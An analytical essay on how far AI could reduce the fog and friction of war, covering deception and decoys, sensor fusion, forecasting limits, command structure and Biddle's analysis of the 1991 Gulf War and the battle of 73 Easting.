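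Technology has not lifted the fog of war, though people have expected it to for decades. Around 2000 Admiral Bill Owens predicted that American commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) point out in *Military Deception* that two decades of progress in information technology did not make this possible. Fog persists partly because it has several causes. A commander may lack information, the enemy may have fed him false information, and some events are unpredictable even with all the information anyone could collect. More intelligence helps with each cause, but in a different way and up to a different point.

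### Information nobody has collected

Under the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no calculation on a set of observations can yield more information about the world than the observations contain. Most military staffs are probably far from that limit, because they leave much of what they collect unused. Suppose an enemy tank reserve could be in any of ten woods, and a drone has time to search three. Searching at random finds the reserve 30% of the time. A better analyst sees from the map that tanks could not reach four of the woods, so the drone searches three of the other six and finds the reserve half the time. Once the analyst has drawn every such inference, only more drones or more time will help.

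Good data processing can be as useful as a new sensor. *From Data to Victory* (2026), an article in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, argues that algorithms and information flows mattered as much as radar to British air defence in the Second World War. But without radar, the algorithms would have had much less data to process.

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks that missing data will keep even very capable AI from preventing surprises. His example in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) is the Cuban missile crisis. The United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner expects a system trained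 only on historical data to make the same kind of mistake.

Reasoning can't replace information, but it can show which information is worth taking a risk to get. No AI could have seen the missiles without photographs, but a better analyst might have treated 38 days without photographs as a reason for doubt and pressed for a flight.

Some of Brenner's other examples arguably count against him. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame of an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the scenario too improbable. Both were failures of reasoning, which better AI is supposed to reduce. Brenner's answer is that AI cannot open a closed mind, and a correct warning is indeed useless if the person in charge ignores it. But that limit comes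 from the people who receive the warning, and a government could loosen it by giving the AI more authority, though this would have obvious dangers.

He also cites Handel's paradox, that a very risky attack seems unlikely to the victim and so becomes less risky for the attacker. AI can take the paradox into account, he writes, but can't remove it. An opponent who randomises poses much the same problem.

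Commanders also often lack information about their own troops. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the American research institute RAND, examines how AI might affect, among other things, the competition between centralised and decentralised command. The RAND team expects armies to keep the existing mixture, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them, rather than have an AI general direct everything from headquarters. Their reason, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is that forward units know things that headquarters doesn't, and vice versa. Cleverer machines at both ends would not close that gap, though better communications might, for as long as the enemy failed to jam them.

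### Information the enemy has planted

Another of the four contests is between hiding and finding. AI will improve finding, according to RAND research reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, because it can quickly combine and analyse data from large numbers of sensors. But the hiding side can also use AI to run sophisticated deception campaigns. The RAND team expects this to keep the contest open, provided armies invest in deception and develop new methods.

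The RAND team calls a system of this sort a "fog of war machine". According to ScienceBlog, it would control swarms of physical and electronic decoys, time troop movements to coincide with gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic and deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. Tanks could remain visible as long as they were hard to pick out among everything else that looks like a tank.

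Edward Geist, one of Burdette's co-authors, had already written about the idea with Marjory Blumenthal in 2019, using the same phrase. They argued that armies had practised deception haphazardly until then. British planners in the Second World War worked informally, but still persuaded the Germans to expect the Allied landing at the Pas-de-Calais instead of in Normandy. Commanders were often reluctant to try deception because it takes troops and effort away from fighting, and is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it.

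Geist and Blumenthal thought machine learning could make deception systematic. They had in mind generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves by competing with the other. The technique is best known for photographs of people who don't exist, but it could also produce realistic sensor readings of military targets. It can also produce images that resemble a real scene but contain nothing a person or machine can identify. A finder needs genuine examples to compare with the fakes when training a detector, and the hider can spoil those examples by mixing fakes into its real signals. The hider also knows the truth about its own forces, while the finder has to build its model from noisy and possibly false data.

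Better reasoning helps an AI tell real targets from fake ones only if its sensors can detect some difference between them. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys, and an enemy system flags 90% of the launchers but also 10% of the decoys. It flags 90 of each, so half of its targets are fake. If a better AI flags 99% of the launchers and only 1% of the decoys, about 92% of its targets are real. But if the decoys look exactly like launchers to every sensor the enemy has, its AI can do no better than pick at random, and on average nine targets in ten will be fake.

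The finder can look for a difference between the decoys and the real launchers. Perhaps fuel trucks visit only the real ones. A clever AI is more likely to think of checking this than a tired analyst, but the hider's AI may respond by sending trucks to the decoys as well. At some point the hider can't afford to make the decoys more realistic. The finder can also stop trying to tell them apart and attack all 1,000, if it has enough missiles. Geist and Blumenthal warn that deception may misdirect some of an attacker's strikes but gives no protection from those that land. They expected it to help attackers in some circumstances and defenders in others, so a weaker state can't count on it to stop a stronger one from winning.

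A separate RAND study from 2022 concluded that adversarial attacks, which hide an object by altering it in ways that confuse image-recognition software, posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied. Attackers would need to know a great deal about the system, they often have no practical way to deliver the attack, and combining several kinds of sensor reduces the danger further. But the study adds that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide that don't target the AI. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper from 2021, is more pessimistic about AI's ability to find hidden objects. It rates AI as better and much faster than people at picking them out from clutter, but describes this ability as fragile.

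An enemy can also corrupt the data before any sensor is involved. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that military systems increasingly mix secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, which are easier to contaminate. It adds that AI can produce forged documents and synthetic images in bulk. The article reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system had led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. It does not blame the error on deliberate deception, but an enemy who wanted to cause such an incident would now know it is possible.

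### Is combining sensor data too hard to compute?

The RAND report also has a mathematical argument that favors the hider. To get a single picture from many sensors, a computer has to decide which detections belong to the same object, a task called information fusion. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND team considers this problem NP-hard, which would mean that no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time.

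A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

If two sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match one set of detections with the other, but a standard method finds the best match almost instantly. With a third sensor there are about 6 × 10³⁶ combinations, and no known method for three or more sensors is fast in every case. The difficulty therefore depends on whether a fast method exists, rather than on the number of combinations.

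The usual reply is that an army doesn't need a method that always works. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that people who expect complexity to keep AI weak rely on many questionable premises, and ignore extra resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that complexity results mostly concern fully general, exact solutions and have no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard too, yet ordinary software finds routes through thousands of cities that are within a few per cent of the shortest. An air force that correctly tracks 95% of an enemy's vehicles likewise has little need for the optimal solution.

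Hard problems do take a lot of computing power to solve by brute force. If each additional vehicle doubled the work, a million times more computing power would allow a side to track only 20 more. But tracking 40 vehicles when its enemy could track only 20 might still win it battles. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Complexity No Bar to AI* takes a middle position, arguing that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty if one asks how hard it is to find an approximate answer in an average case.

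War complicates this because a hider can arrange its decoys to produce the situations in which the finder's shortcuts fail. Geist and Blumenthal expected "fog of war machines" to do this. They also wrote that any method of fusion depends on its assumptions, and that wrong assumptions would mislead even a superintelligent AI. However, the hider would have to know or guess which shortcuts the finder uses, and it has a limited number of trucks and decoys.

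NP-hardness is thus a fairly weak reason to expect a limit. The identical decoys are a better reason, because the finder's AI could solve the fusion problem perfectly and still fail to identify the real launchers.

### Events that nobody can forecast

A commander with complete and accurate information about today would still be uncertain about next month. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained why in the nineteenth century, in a passage that Isegoria's *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (2014) reproduces. He called a system stable if a tiny change now leads only to a tiny change later, and unstable if a tiny change can make a substantial difference within a limited time. Scientists now call this kind of instability "sensitivity to initial conditions," and it is the defining feature of chaos.

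The historian Alan Beyerchen applied the idea to war in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992). He asks why *On War* seems to offer a theory while denying that war allows the simplification, generalisation or prediction that theories normally need. He argues that Clausewitz understood war as nonlinear, meaning that effects need not be proportional to their causes. Clausewitz wrote that a theory of war should be like an object suspended between three magnets. Beyerchen took the image literally, because a pendulum swinging over three magnets follows an erratic path, and the slightest change in its starting point can change where it stops. *War Is the Storm* (2022), from the Naval War College Review, also places complexity at the core of Clausewitz's theory.

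If small errors double at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the time for which a forecast remains useful:

forecast horizon = doubling time of errors × log₂(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose a staff knows an enemy column's position to within a kilometre, and the error in its forecast doubles every day. Its plan works as long as the forecast is off by no more than 32 kilometres. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast is good for five days. If new sensors locate the column to within a metre, the forecast is good for 15 days. Each further thousandfold improvement in precision adds another ten days.

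| Initial error reduced by a factor of | Time gained if errors double hourly | Daily | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hour | 1 day | 1 month |
| 10 | 3.3 hours | 3.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hours | 20 days | 20 months |

Better reasoning does not remove these severely diminishing returns, because the formula already assumes that the forecaster has a perfect model of how events unfold. A more intelligent AI would have a better model than a human staff, so its forecasts would come closer to the horizon in the table but not go past it. It could, however, devise a plan that tolerates larger errors. If the plan against the column still worked when the forecast was off by 128 kilometres, the staff would gain two days without any new sensor.

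Nobody has measured how fast errors double in a war, or shown that they do so at a steady rate. Brenner, who draws on the weather research behind the "butterfly effect", thinks that politics and war are harder to forecast than weather. Unlike the weather, governments react to each other's moves, so a forecast that one side acts on may change what the other side does. He expects AI to lengthen warning times by hours or days, but he expects the warnings to remain probabilistic. He extends this to AGI because he thinks it would by definition be humanlike and so inherit human quirks. That part of his argument is weaker, because an AI could outperform people without resembling them.

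An army can often manage without long forecasts if it keeps correcting short ones. If errors double daily, a commander who gets an equally precise new measurement every six hours never works with an error more than 19% larger than the original. Fast AI is well suited to this, provided that information keeps arriving and the troops can change course in time. It helps much less with decisions that take months to carry out or can't be reversed, such as launching a seaborne invasion, choosing which weapons to build, or going to war at all.

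The winner of a contest can sometimes be predicted even when its course cannot. Nobody could have forecast the moves in Ataraxos's twenty Stratego games against Niemeijer, but a forecast that the program would win most of them would have been correct. If one of the three magnets were far stronger than the others, the pendulum would nearly always end up there, by a route that nobody could predict. Chaos therefore limits how far ahead a superior AI can plan, but it doesn't necessarily limit the AI's chance of winning.

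A side may also need only to know more than its enemy. If errors double daily, a side whose measurements are a thousand times more precise can forecast ten days further ahead. That could be a large advantage in a fast campaign, even if both sides' forecasts are useless after a month. But knowing more than the enemy is not always enough. A state that wanted to destroy all of a rival's nuclear missiles in one attack would have to know where every one of them was, however little the rival knew.

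### How transparent is the battlefield in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of how much fog remains when both sides have cheap sensors everywhere. By 2025 drones watched the front so closely that any vehicle near it risked attack within minutes, and both armies began sending soldiers forward on foot in very small groups. According to a 2026 piece that Issues in Science and Technology published under the heading of fiction, Ukrainian systems process more than 600,000 reports on enemy locations a month, or about 14 a minute. In the piece, two Ukrainian programs, Delta and Kropyva, analyse the same data and recommend different targets to a commander who has minutes to decide. The scene may be invented, but the problem is plausible. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, had already predicted that AI might thicken the fog instead of clearing it.

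Surprise is still possible despite all this surveillance. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and took several hundred square kilometres before Russia could organise a defence. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries parked near air bases deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged strategic bombers. In August 2025 small groups of Russian infantry slipped more than ten kilometres through thinly held Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), a report on the lessons of Ukraine, finds that technologies such as drones and AI create opportunities as well as difficulties for deceivers.

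In each case the victim could in principle have seen the forces involved. Sensors are good at showing where things are near the front, but much worse at showing what the enemy intends, or what is happening hundreds of kilometres away where nobody thinks to look. Fog allowed a weaker side to hurt a stronger one, but not enough to deny it victory. Russia recovered almost all of the ground it had lost in Kursk by the following spring, and the attack on the bombers did not end Russian air strikes.

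Much better AI might have made some of these surprises harder. The lorries drove to the air bases on public roads, and nobody had a reason to regard them as weapons. If a million lorries were on Russian roads that week, a system that wrongly flagged one in ten would have produced 100,000 false alarms, too many for the police to check. A system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would have produced 100, and the police could have searched all of those lorries. But the system would have needed records of what the lorries were carrying and where they were going, and a person or machine would first have had to think of checking freight traffic for a threat to the bombers.

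## Friction: between decision and effect

Even a perfect warning about the lorries in Russia would have helped only if the police had stopped the right ones in time. Anything that might have kept the police from doing so is friction. Clausewitz's first known use of the word is in a letter of September 1806, about two weeks before Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstädt. The army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that constant friction with other people's opinions was paralysing its most gifted officer.

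By 1812 Clausewitz had listed eight sources of friction, including the difficulty of supplying an army, the gap between its strength on paper and in the field, and the tendency to abandon a good plan at the sight of a real battle. In *On War* he compares a general to a traveller delayed by small setbacks that add up. The traveller expects an easy end to the day's journey, but finds no fresh horses, bad roads and hilly country, and is glad to reach any shelter after dark.

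Delays add up quickly when a plan needs everything to go right. If an attack can start only when all 20 of its columns are in place, and each has a 95% chance of being on time, the attack starts on time only 36% of the time. A better plan that needs any 17 of the columns would start on time 98% of the time, even though each column is just as likely to be late. Intelligence can therefore reduce some friction, and Clausewitz thought that experience, realistic exercises and a commander of genius all helped.

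### 1940 and 1991

Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, had worked on a survey of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), he concludes that new technology cannot eliminate friction but can "alter its manifestations".

His main evidence is a comparison of two short, lopsided campaigns, Germany's conquest of France and the Low Countries in May 1940 and the American-led coalition's defeat of Iraq in 1991. The coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs. Yet low cloud over Baghdad spoiled or cancelled most of the strikes that F-117 stealth aircraft were due to make on the war's second and third nights. Pilots flew higher to avoid Iraqi guns, which made their unguided bombs less accurate. On the ground, the commander of the main armoured corps stopped for the first night, although the theatre commander, General Norman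 Schwarzkopf, wanted him to press on. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading forces were.

Both victors achieved less than they might have. About 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk in 1940, and in 1991 parts of the Republican Guard, which the coalition had meant to destroy, got away and threatened Kuwait again three years later. Watts also compares how quickly the two sides in each war made and carried out decisions. He likens Germany's advantage by mid-May 1940 to getting two moves in chess for each of the opponent's, and thinks the coalition's advantage over Iraq was at least as large. He therefore suggests that half a century of technology had not greatly changed the difference in friction between winner and loser.

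This is thin evidence, as Watts partly concedes. Nobody has a scale for measuring friction, and he chose two campaigns that resembled each other. His finding that friction persists also depends partly on his broad definition, which covers chance, political limits, the enemy's free will and even fog. No machine could remove all of that, so we can infer little from friction's persistence about how much of it better AI could remove.

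Watts argues more persuasively that the difference between the two sides' friction matters more than the total. The coalition only needed its plans to run more smoothly than Iraq's. Friction made the coalition's victory less complete but didn't protect Iraq from defeat.

### How much time faster thinking can save

Some friction takes the form of delay, and here the limit on what AI can do is easy to calculate. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If thinking takes up a share p of a military cycle, from one decision to the next, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, then

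speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An air force might run a 24-hour cycle with 6 hours of planning and 18 hours of movement, loading and flight. Planning ten times faster cuts the 6 hours to 36 minutes and the whole cycle to 18.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.29. Instant planning would raise the speed-up only to 1.33, because further progress in AI could save at most the remaining 36 minutes.

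| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the air force above) | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% (perhaps a cyber operation) | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

A speed-up of 1.33 gives the air force four moves for every three by an enemy that still takes 24 hours. That is useful, but well short of the two-for-one ratio that Watts saw in 1940. To reach that ratio, the air force would also have to cut the remaining 18 hours to 12 and have enough munitions to keep up the pace.

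In cyber operations, by contrast, attackers may spend most of their time studying the target and writing code, which then runs almost instantly. If thinking takes 90% of the cycle, a tenfold speedup in thinking makes the whole cycle 5.3 times faster, and instant thinking makes it 10 times faster. The cap is therefore low where people and machines have to cross physical distance, and much higher where nearly all the work is mental.

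Real cycles are less tidy, because staffs often plan tomorrow's operation while today's is under way. If the six hours of planning fit inside the 18 hours of movement, the cycle already takes only 18 hours, and instant planning doesn't shorten it. Instant planning still lets the staff wait until the last minute and use fresher information. A better plan may also shorten the physical part, for example by sending aircraft on shorter routes. Time people spend checking the AI's work reduces the gain. An hour of human review after an instant plan lowers the speed-up from 1.33 to 1.26, so an army in a hurry has a reason to skip the review.

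Large headquarters may gain the most from AI. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that they have grown to handle more information and more decisions, that this growth has brought diminishing returns and worse coordination problems, and that AI agents could take over routine staff work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared three designs for smaller staffs that use AI, and its *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* reports that AI is shortening decisions from days to minutes. If a staff needs three days to plan an operation that takes one day to carry out, instant planning would cut the cycle from four days to one.

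The study's key findings, reprinted in The Republic of Agora (2025), go further and call speed "a surrogate for force size". But the study tested models of staffs, not armies in combat, and the arithmetic suggests that speed can substitute for force size only where planning is the main source of delay.

### Prediction is not judgment

Some decisions take a long time because people disagree about what they want. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish prediction, which means using available information to fill in what is missing, from judgment, which means deciding how much each outcome is worth. They argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. Because both may be scarce in war, they expect AI to increase organisational friction and controversy, and to make people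 more important.

A targeting system might estimate an 80% chance that a building is an enemy command post. Whether to bomb it depends on how bad it would be to hit the wrong building. A commander who considers that mistake nine times as bad as letting a real command post go should strike only if the chance is above 90%. One who considers the two errors equally bad should strike at anything above 50%. Given the same 80% estimate, the first holds back and the second attacks. Better prediction would move the estimate towards 0 or 100%, where the two commanders would agree, but if it stayed between 50% and 90%, they would still have to settle their disagreement themselves.

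Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds that commercial AI depends on stable institutions that war tends to disrupt. He goes through Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's eight conditions under which machine learning works well, which include plenty of past examples, clear goals and feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. War rarely offers these, and if AI makes war faster, the last condition will be even harder to meet. Lindsay accepts that AI can do well-defined military jobs, and sees many uses for it in logistics, administration and intelligence.

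His argument is partly about an older kind of AI. One of the eight conditions is that the task needs no long chains of reasoning, but recent systems can handle tasks with many steps. Even so, a more capable system would not resolve a cabinet's quarrel over its war aims, and it would still have few major wars to learn from.

Governments might avoid part of the problem by deciding in advance. If ministers set the threshold at 90%, a machine can apply it to thousands of buildings without further approval, although the rule may fit badly in situations they did not foresee. Lindsay, quoted by Georgia Tech, asks when people will automate judgment and whether parts of it can't be automated. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack both data and judgment. Such attacks could presumably include provoking political arguments over what the machines are allowed to do.

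### Why headquarters cannot run everything

An AI general at headquarters might not fully prevent confusion like that of 1806, because it would still lack information that only the forward units have. For that reason, the RAND team expected command to stay partly decentralised.

Concentrating command in one place is also dangerous. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes a US Army general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts", because drones make large headquarters easy to find and hit. A RAND study that the US Air Force requested in 2019 likewise describes the Air Force's centralised air operations centres as a significant vulnerability.

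Decentralised AI agents may work at cross purposes. CSIS warns that they can fragment an army's efforts if they don't share a common logic of command. Running the same model with the same orders in every battalion could help, because each battalion could then make a better guess than human officers can at what the others will do when the radios fail. It would still guess wrongly whenever a neighbour had seen something it had not.

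### Do robots remove friction?

Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, argues that new technologies reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and may add new ones. Gardner expects friction to last as long as humans take part in war. An obvious objection is that machines could replace the humans. A machine feels no fear and does not get tired, and software can do in minutes work that takes a staff all night. The objection also applies to Watts, because he reduces all the sources of friction on his list to things that stop people from thinking clearly and acting effectively.

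In an early example from Ukraine, the 3rd Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to aerial drones and explosive-carrying ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry taking part. This is the brigade's own account. Its men still operated the machines from a distance, so they could attack a defended position without overcoming the fear of walking up to it. The use of AI to rank targets in the war on Iran is an example of the other saving, in staff work.

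But machines have frictions of their own. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (Scharre, 2024) points out that most drones in Ukraine are remotely piloted and depend completely on the link to their operators, which an enemy can jam. Autonomy removes the need for that link but increases reliance on software. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, with nobody jamming or shooting at the boats, one autonomous boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck while officials were trying to fix the software (Reuters, August 2025).

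The computer scientist David Parnas gave the classic account of this problem in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on the computers for President Reagan's planned missile defence system. He argued, as Lindsay retells it, that military software becomes reliable only after people have used and repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to navy ships by helicopter and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile defence system would have to work the first time, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against weapons whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day. AI that finds and repairs faults in minutes would weaken this argument considerably for a long war, but it would help less in a short one, because someone or something first has to notice the fault.

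Misplaced trust is another source of friction. In the case of the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded, faster staff work only led them to a mistake sooner. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI command systems shift much of the thinking from people to machines, as well as speeding up existing procedures. In the foreword, the US Army War College Press calls for systems that show their uncertainty and encourage people to question them. That would reduce errors, but the questioning would add time back to the cycle.

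Machine friction is probably easier to reduce than the human kind, because engineers who fix a fault can fix it in every copy, while every new recruit has to learn to cope with fear. But copies also fail together. If each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 1% chance of freezing in an attack, about ten will freeze and the attack will go on. If 1,000 identical robots share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in each attack, the average number of failures is the same, but the flaw will disable none of them in about 99 attacks out of 100 and all of them in the other.

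## Skill, technology and the one-sided result of the 1991 Gulf War

The American-led coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 faced low cloud, disputed orders and a commander who lost track of his leading units, but only about 240 of its 795,000 troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) compares this loss rate with those of earlier lopsided victories. Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times as high. The most accurate forecast published before the war overestimated coalition losses by a factor of three, and most forecasts were too high by a factor of more than ten.

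The victory soon became a precedent. War on the Rocks quotes the Pentagon's final report to Congress, which saw in it the possibilities of a "military-technological revolution in warfare". Aschenbrenner (2024) uses it as a precedent for AI. An anonymous set of notes on his essay, *AGI as National Security*, sums up the analogy. A technology lead of 20 to 30 years gave the coalition total dominance over an army of similar size, and a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive. (Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the forecast. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it.)

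The analogy is only as good as its assumption that technology produced the result, and scholars have disputed that since the ceasefire.

### The usual explanations

Air power is the most popular explanation for the one-sided result. Malkasian writes that it had not been the decisive arm for forty years and that the Gulf War "dramatically changed this verdict". Six weeks of bombing destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks in and around Kuwait. But about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived, according to Biddle, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than 24% of its tanks. He estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other vehicles fought back when the coalition attacked on the ground. For comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. If those 1,200 Iraqi vehicles had done as well as Arab tanks did against Israel in 1967,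 they would have destroyed about 160 coalition vehicles, rather than the actual figure of about 40.

Others credit better weapons on the ground, above all the American M1A1 tank. Its thermal sights worked at night and through dust, and its gun could destroy a target 3,000 metres away with the first shot. The US Marines, however, attacked mostly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, few of which had thermal sights, and lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. Biddle also points to the Army's National Training Center in California, where units with M1A1s fight mock battles against a resident force that imitates an army with Soviet T-72 tanks. The resident force almost always wins. Fighting on the same ground all year must help it, but its success suggests that good equipment alone doesn't guarantee an easy victory.

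Troop numbers explain less of the result than one might expect. The coalition had far more troops overall, and Aschenbrenner's analogy is wrong on this point if it assumes that the armies were of similar size. American commanders put Iraqi strength at about 545,000, but *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller 1995) cites a congressional report that estimated only 183,000 Iraqi troops were there when the ground war began. By that estimate, the coalition outnumbered them by more than four to one. In several of the main battles, though, the two sides were about equal in size. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade made a frontal attack on a roughly equal-sized Iraqi brigade in prepared positions and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without suffering any casualties.

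Mueller thinks Iraqi weakness decided the war. He argues that Iraqi soldiers mostly made little real effort, had remarkably poor leaders, and had largely lost the will to fight before the bombing began. The remnants of one company surrendered to a newspaper reporter. Biddle agrees about the conscripts near the border, but not about the Republican Guard. Guard infantry kept firing when American tanks were only a few hundred metres away, and some hid until the tanks had passed, then shot at them from behind.

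A related view puts the quality of the winning troops first. In *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997), the military historian Trevor Dupuy tries to measure that quality. He divides the ratio of combat power that two armies showed in a battle by the ratio that their numbers, weapons and posture would predict. By this measure, 100 German soldiers in one offensive of 1943 were worth about 240 Soviet soldiers with comparable equipment, while the German advantage over the Western Allies averaged only about 1.2 to 1. The measure also includes luck, surprise and anything else that Dupuy's model leaves out. He quotes the Israeli general Rafael Eytan, who said of his victory over Syria in 1982 that if the two armies had swapped weapons, "the result would have been absolutely the same". Dupuy believes that the Americans would have overwhelmed Iraq even without the air war, with somewhat higher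 losses.

Biddle objects to explanations based on skill or morale because earlier victors had a similar advantage. Israel in 1967, the British against the Italians in 1941 and the Royal Marines in the Falklands in 1982 all had much better troops than their enemies, yet each had a loss rate at least ten times the coalition's. He admits that such gaps cannot be measured precisely, but no one has shown that the gap in 1991 was the largest in history.

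### Technology made mistakes more expensive

Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. He uses "skill" mostly to mean force employment, which is how an army uses its troops and weapons, through cover, dispersion, concealment, warning and coordination of arms. Iraq's force employment was poor, and the coalition's new weapons made this far more dangerous than it had been in earlier wars.

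Three of the Republican Guard's mistakes show what he means. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil. The Guard piled sand around its tanks on the surface, which made them visible for thousands of metres across the flat desert and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells go through the sand, through the vehicle behind it and out into the distance. The Guard also failed to coordinate its artillery with its tanks and infantry. Finally, its forward observation posts didn't warn the main force that the Americans were coming, although a one-word radio message would have been enough. A captured lieutenant later recalled that he learned of the attack when the turret of the next tank blew off.

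Such mistakes would have hurt any twentieth-century army, but would not always have destroyed it. In March 1918 British errors let the Germans advance 40 miles, but the Allied front survived, and the Germans suffered an estimated 250,000 casualties in the offensive. Attackers on foot with light machine guns had a limited ability to exploit such errors, whereas in 1991 tanks that could hit a target 3,000 metres away in a sandstorm could exploit them to destroy a brigade.

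Air power also contributed indirectly by changing how Iraqi crews behaved. After weeks of bombing, they had learned that vehicles were the main targets, so they stayed out of them and ran for shelters when anything exploded. When the ground attack came without warning, many crews took it for another air raid. In one sector, the first observed Iraqi shots came about 18 minutes after the first contact with the main Iraqi line. This may help explain how Marines with old tanks did so well.

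The attackers needed skill too. At the battle of 73 Easting, the American regiment kept its formation through a long march in a sandstorm and then hit with 85% of its shots.

### Refighting 73 Easting

The battle took place on 26 February 1991. Three American cavalry troops sent to scout ran into a Republican Guard brigade and wiped it out. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, and the US Army reconstructed the battle in enough detail for researchers to rerun it on a computer under different conditions. Biddle used a combat model called Janus to vary two Iraqi errors (poor positions and no warning), two American advantages (thermal sights and air supremacy) and the skill of the American advance.

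| American advantages | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | Both, as in the real battle | 2 |
| Both | None | Nearly 50 |
| Both | No warning | 5 |
| Both | Poor positions | About 2 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Air supremacy only | Both | 16 |
| Neither | Both | 40 |
| Both, but with a straggling advance | Both | Over 25 |

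The effect of correcting one Iraqi error depended on whether the other was corrected too. Better positions alone raised American losses by three vehicles and a warning alone raised them by almost none, but the two together raised them by nearly 48. With both errors corrected, Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30.

Either error alone let the Americans use one of their advantages fully. A properly dug-in tank sits entirely below ground, with only the commander looking out, and moves up to fire when he sees something. The Americans' thermal sights can't detect it before then, so the fight happens at short range and they lose the benefit of seeing farther. But if nobody has warned the crew, the tank may be empty when the Americans arrive. If the crew is ready but the tank is behind a pile of sand instead of below ground, the Americans can destroy it from farther away than the crew can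 see.

The table also shows that the value of a technology depends on the enemy. Thermal sights saved the Americans about 37 vehicles when the Iraqis had warning but poor positions, and 14 when the Iraqis made both errors. No run tested older technology against an error-free defence, which would have been the most direct test of Biddle's claim that a skilled defence blunts new weapons. But when the Americans had both advantages and the Iraqis made no errors, the Americans lost nearly 50 of their 68 vehicles, so the advantages together can't have saved more than about 20.

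### How far to trust it

Biddle notes that a simulation lacks the realism of actual events. The model reproduced the real battle fairly well, with two American vehicles lost on average against one in reality. Its main weakness is that the simulated troops perform to American standards except where the researchers build in a mistake. So even the simulated Iraqis who made both errors shot, maintained their vehicles and coordinated their fire much better than the real ones did, and those who made neither were close to a first-rate army with Soviet equipment. The real Republican Guard would have had to correct far more than these two errors to do as well.

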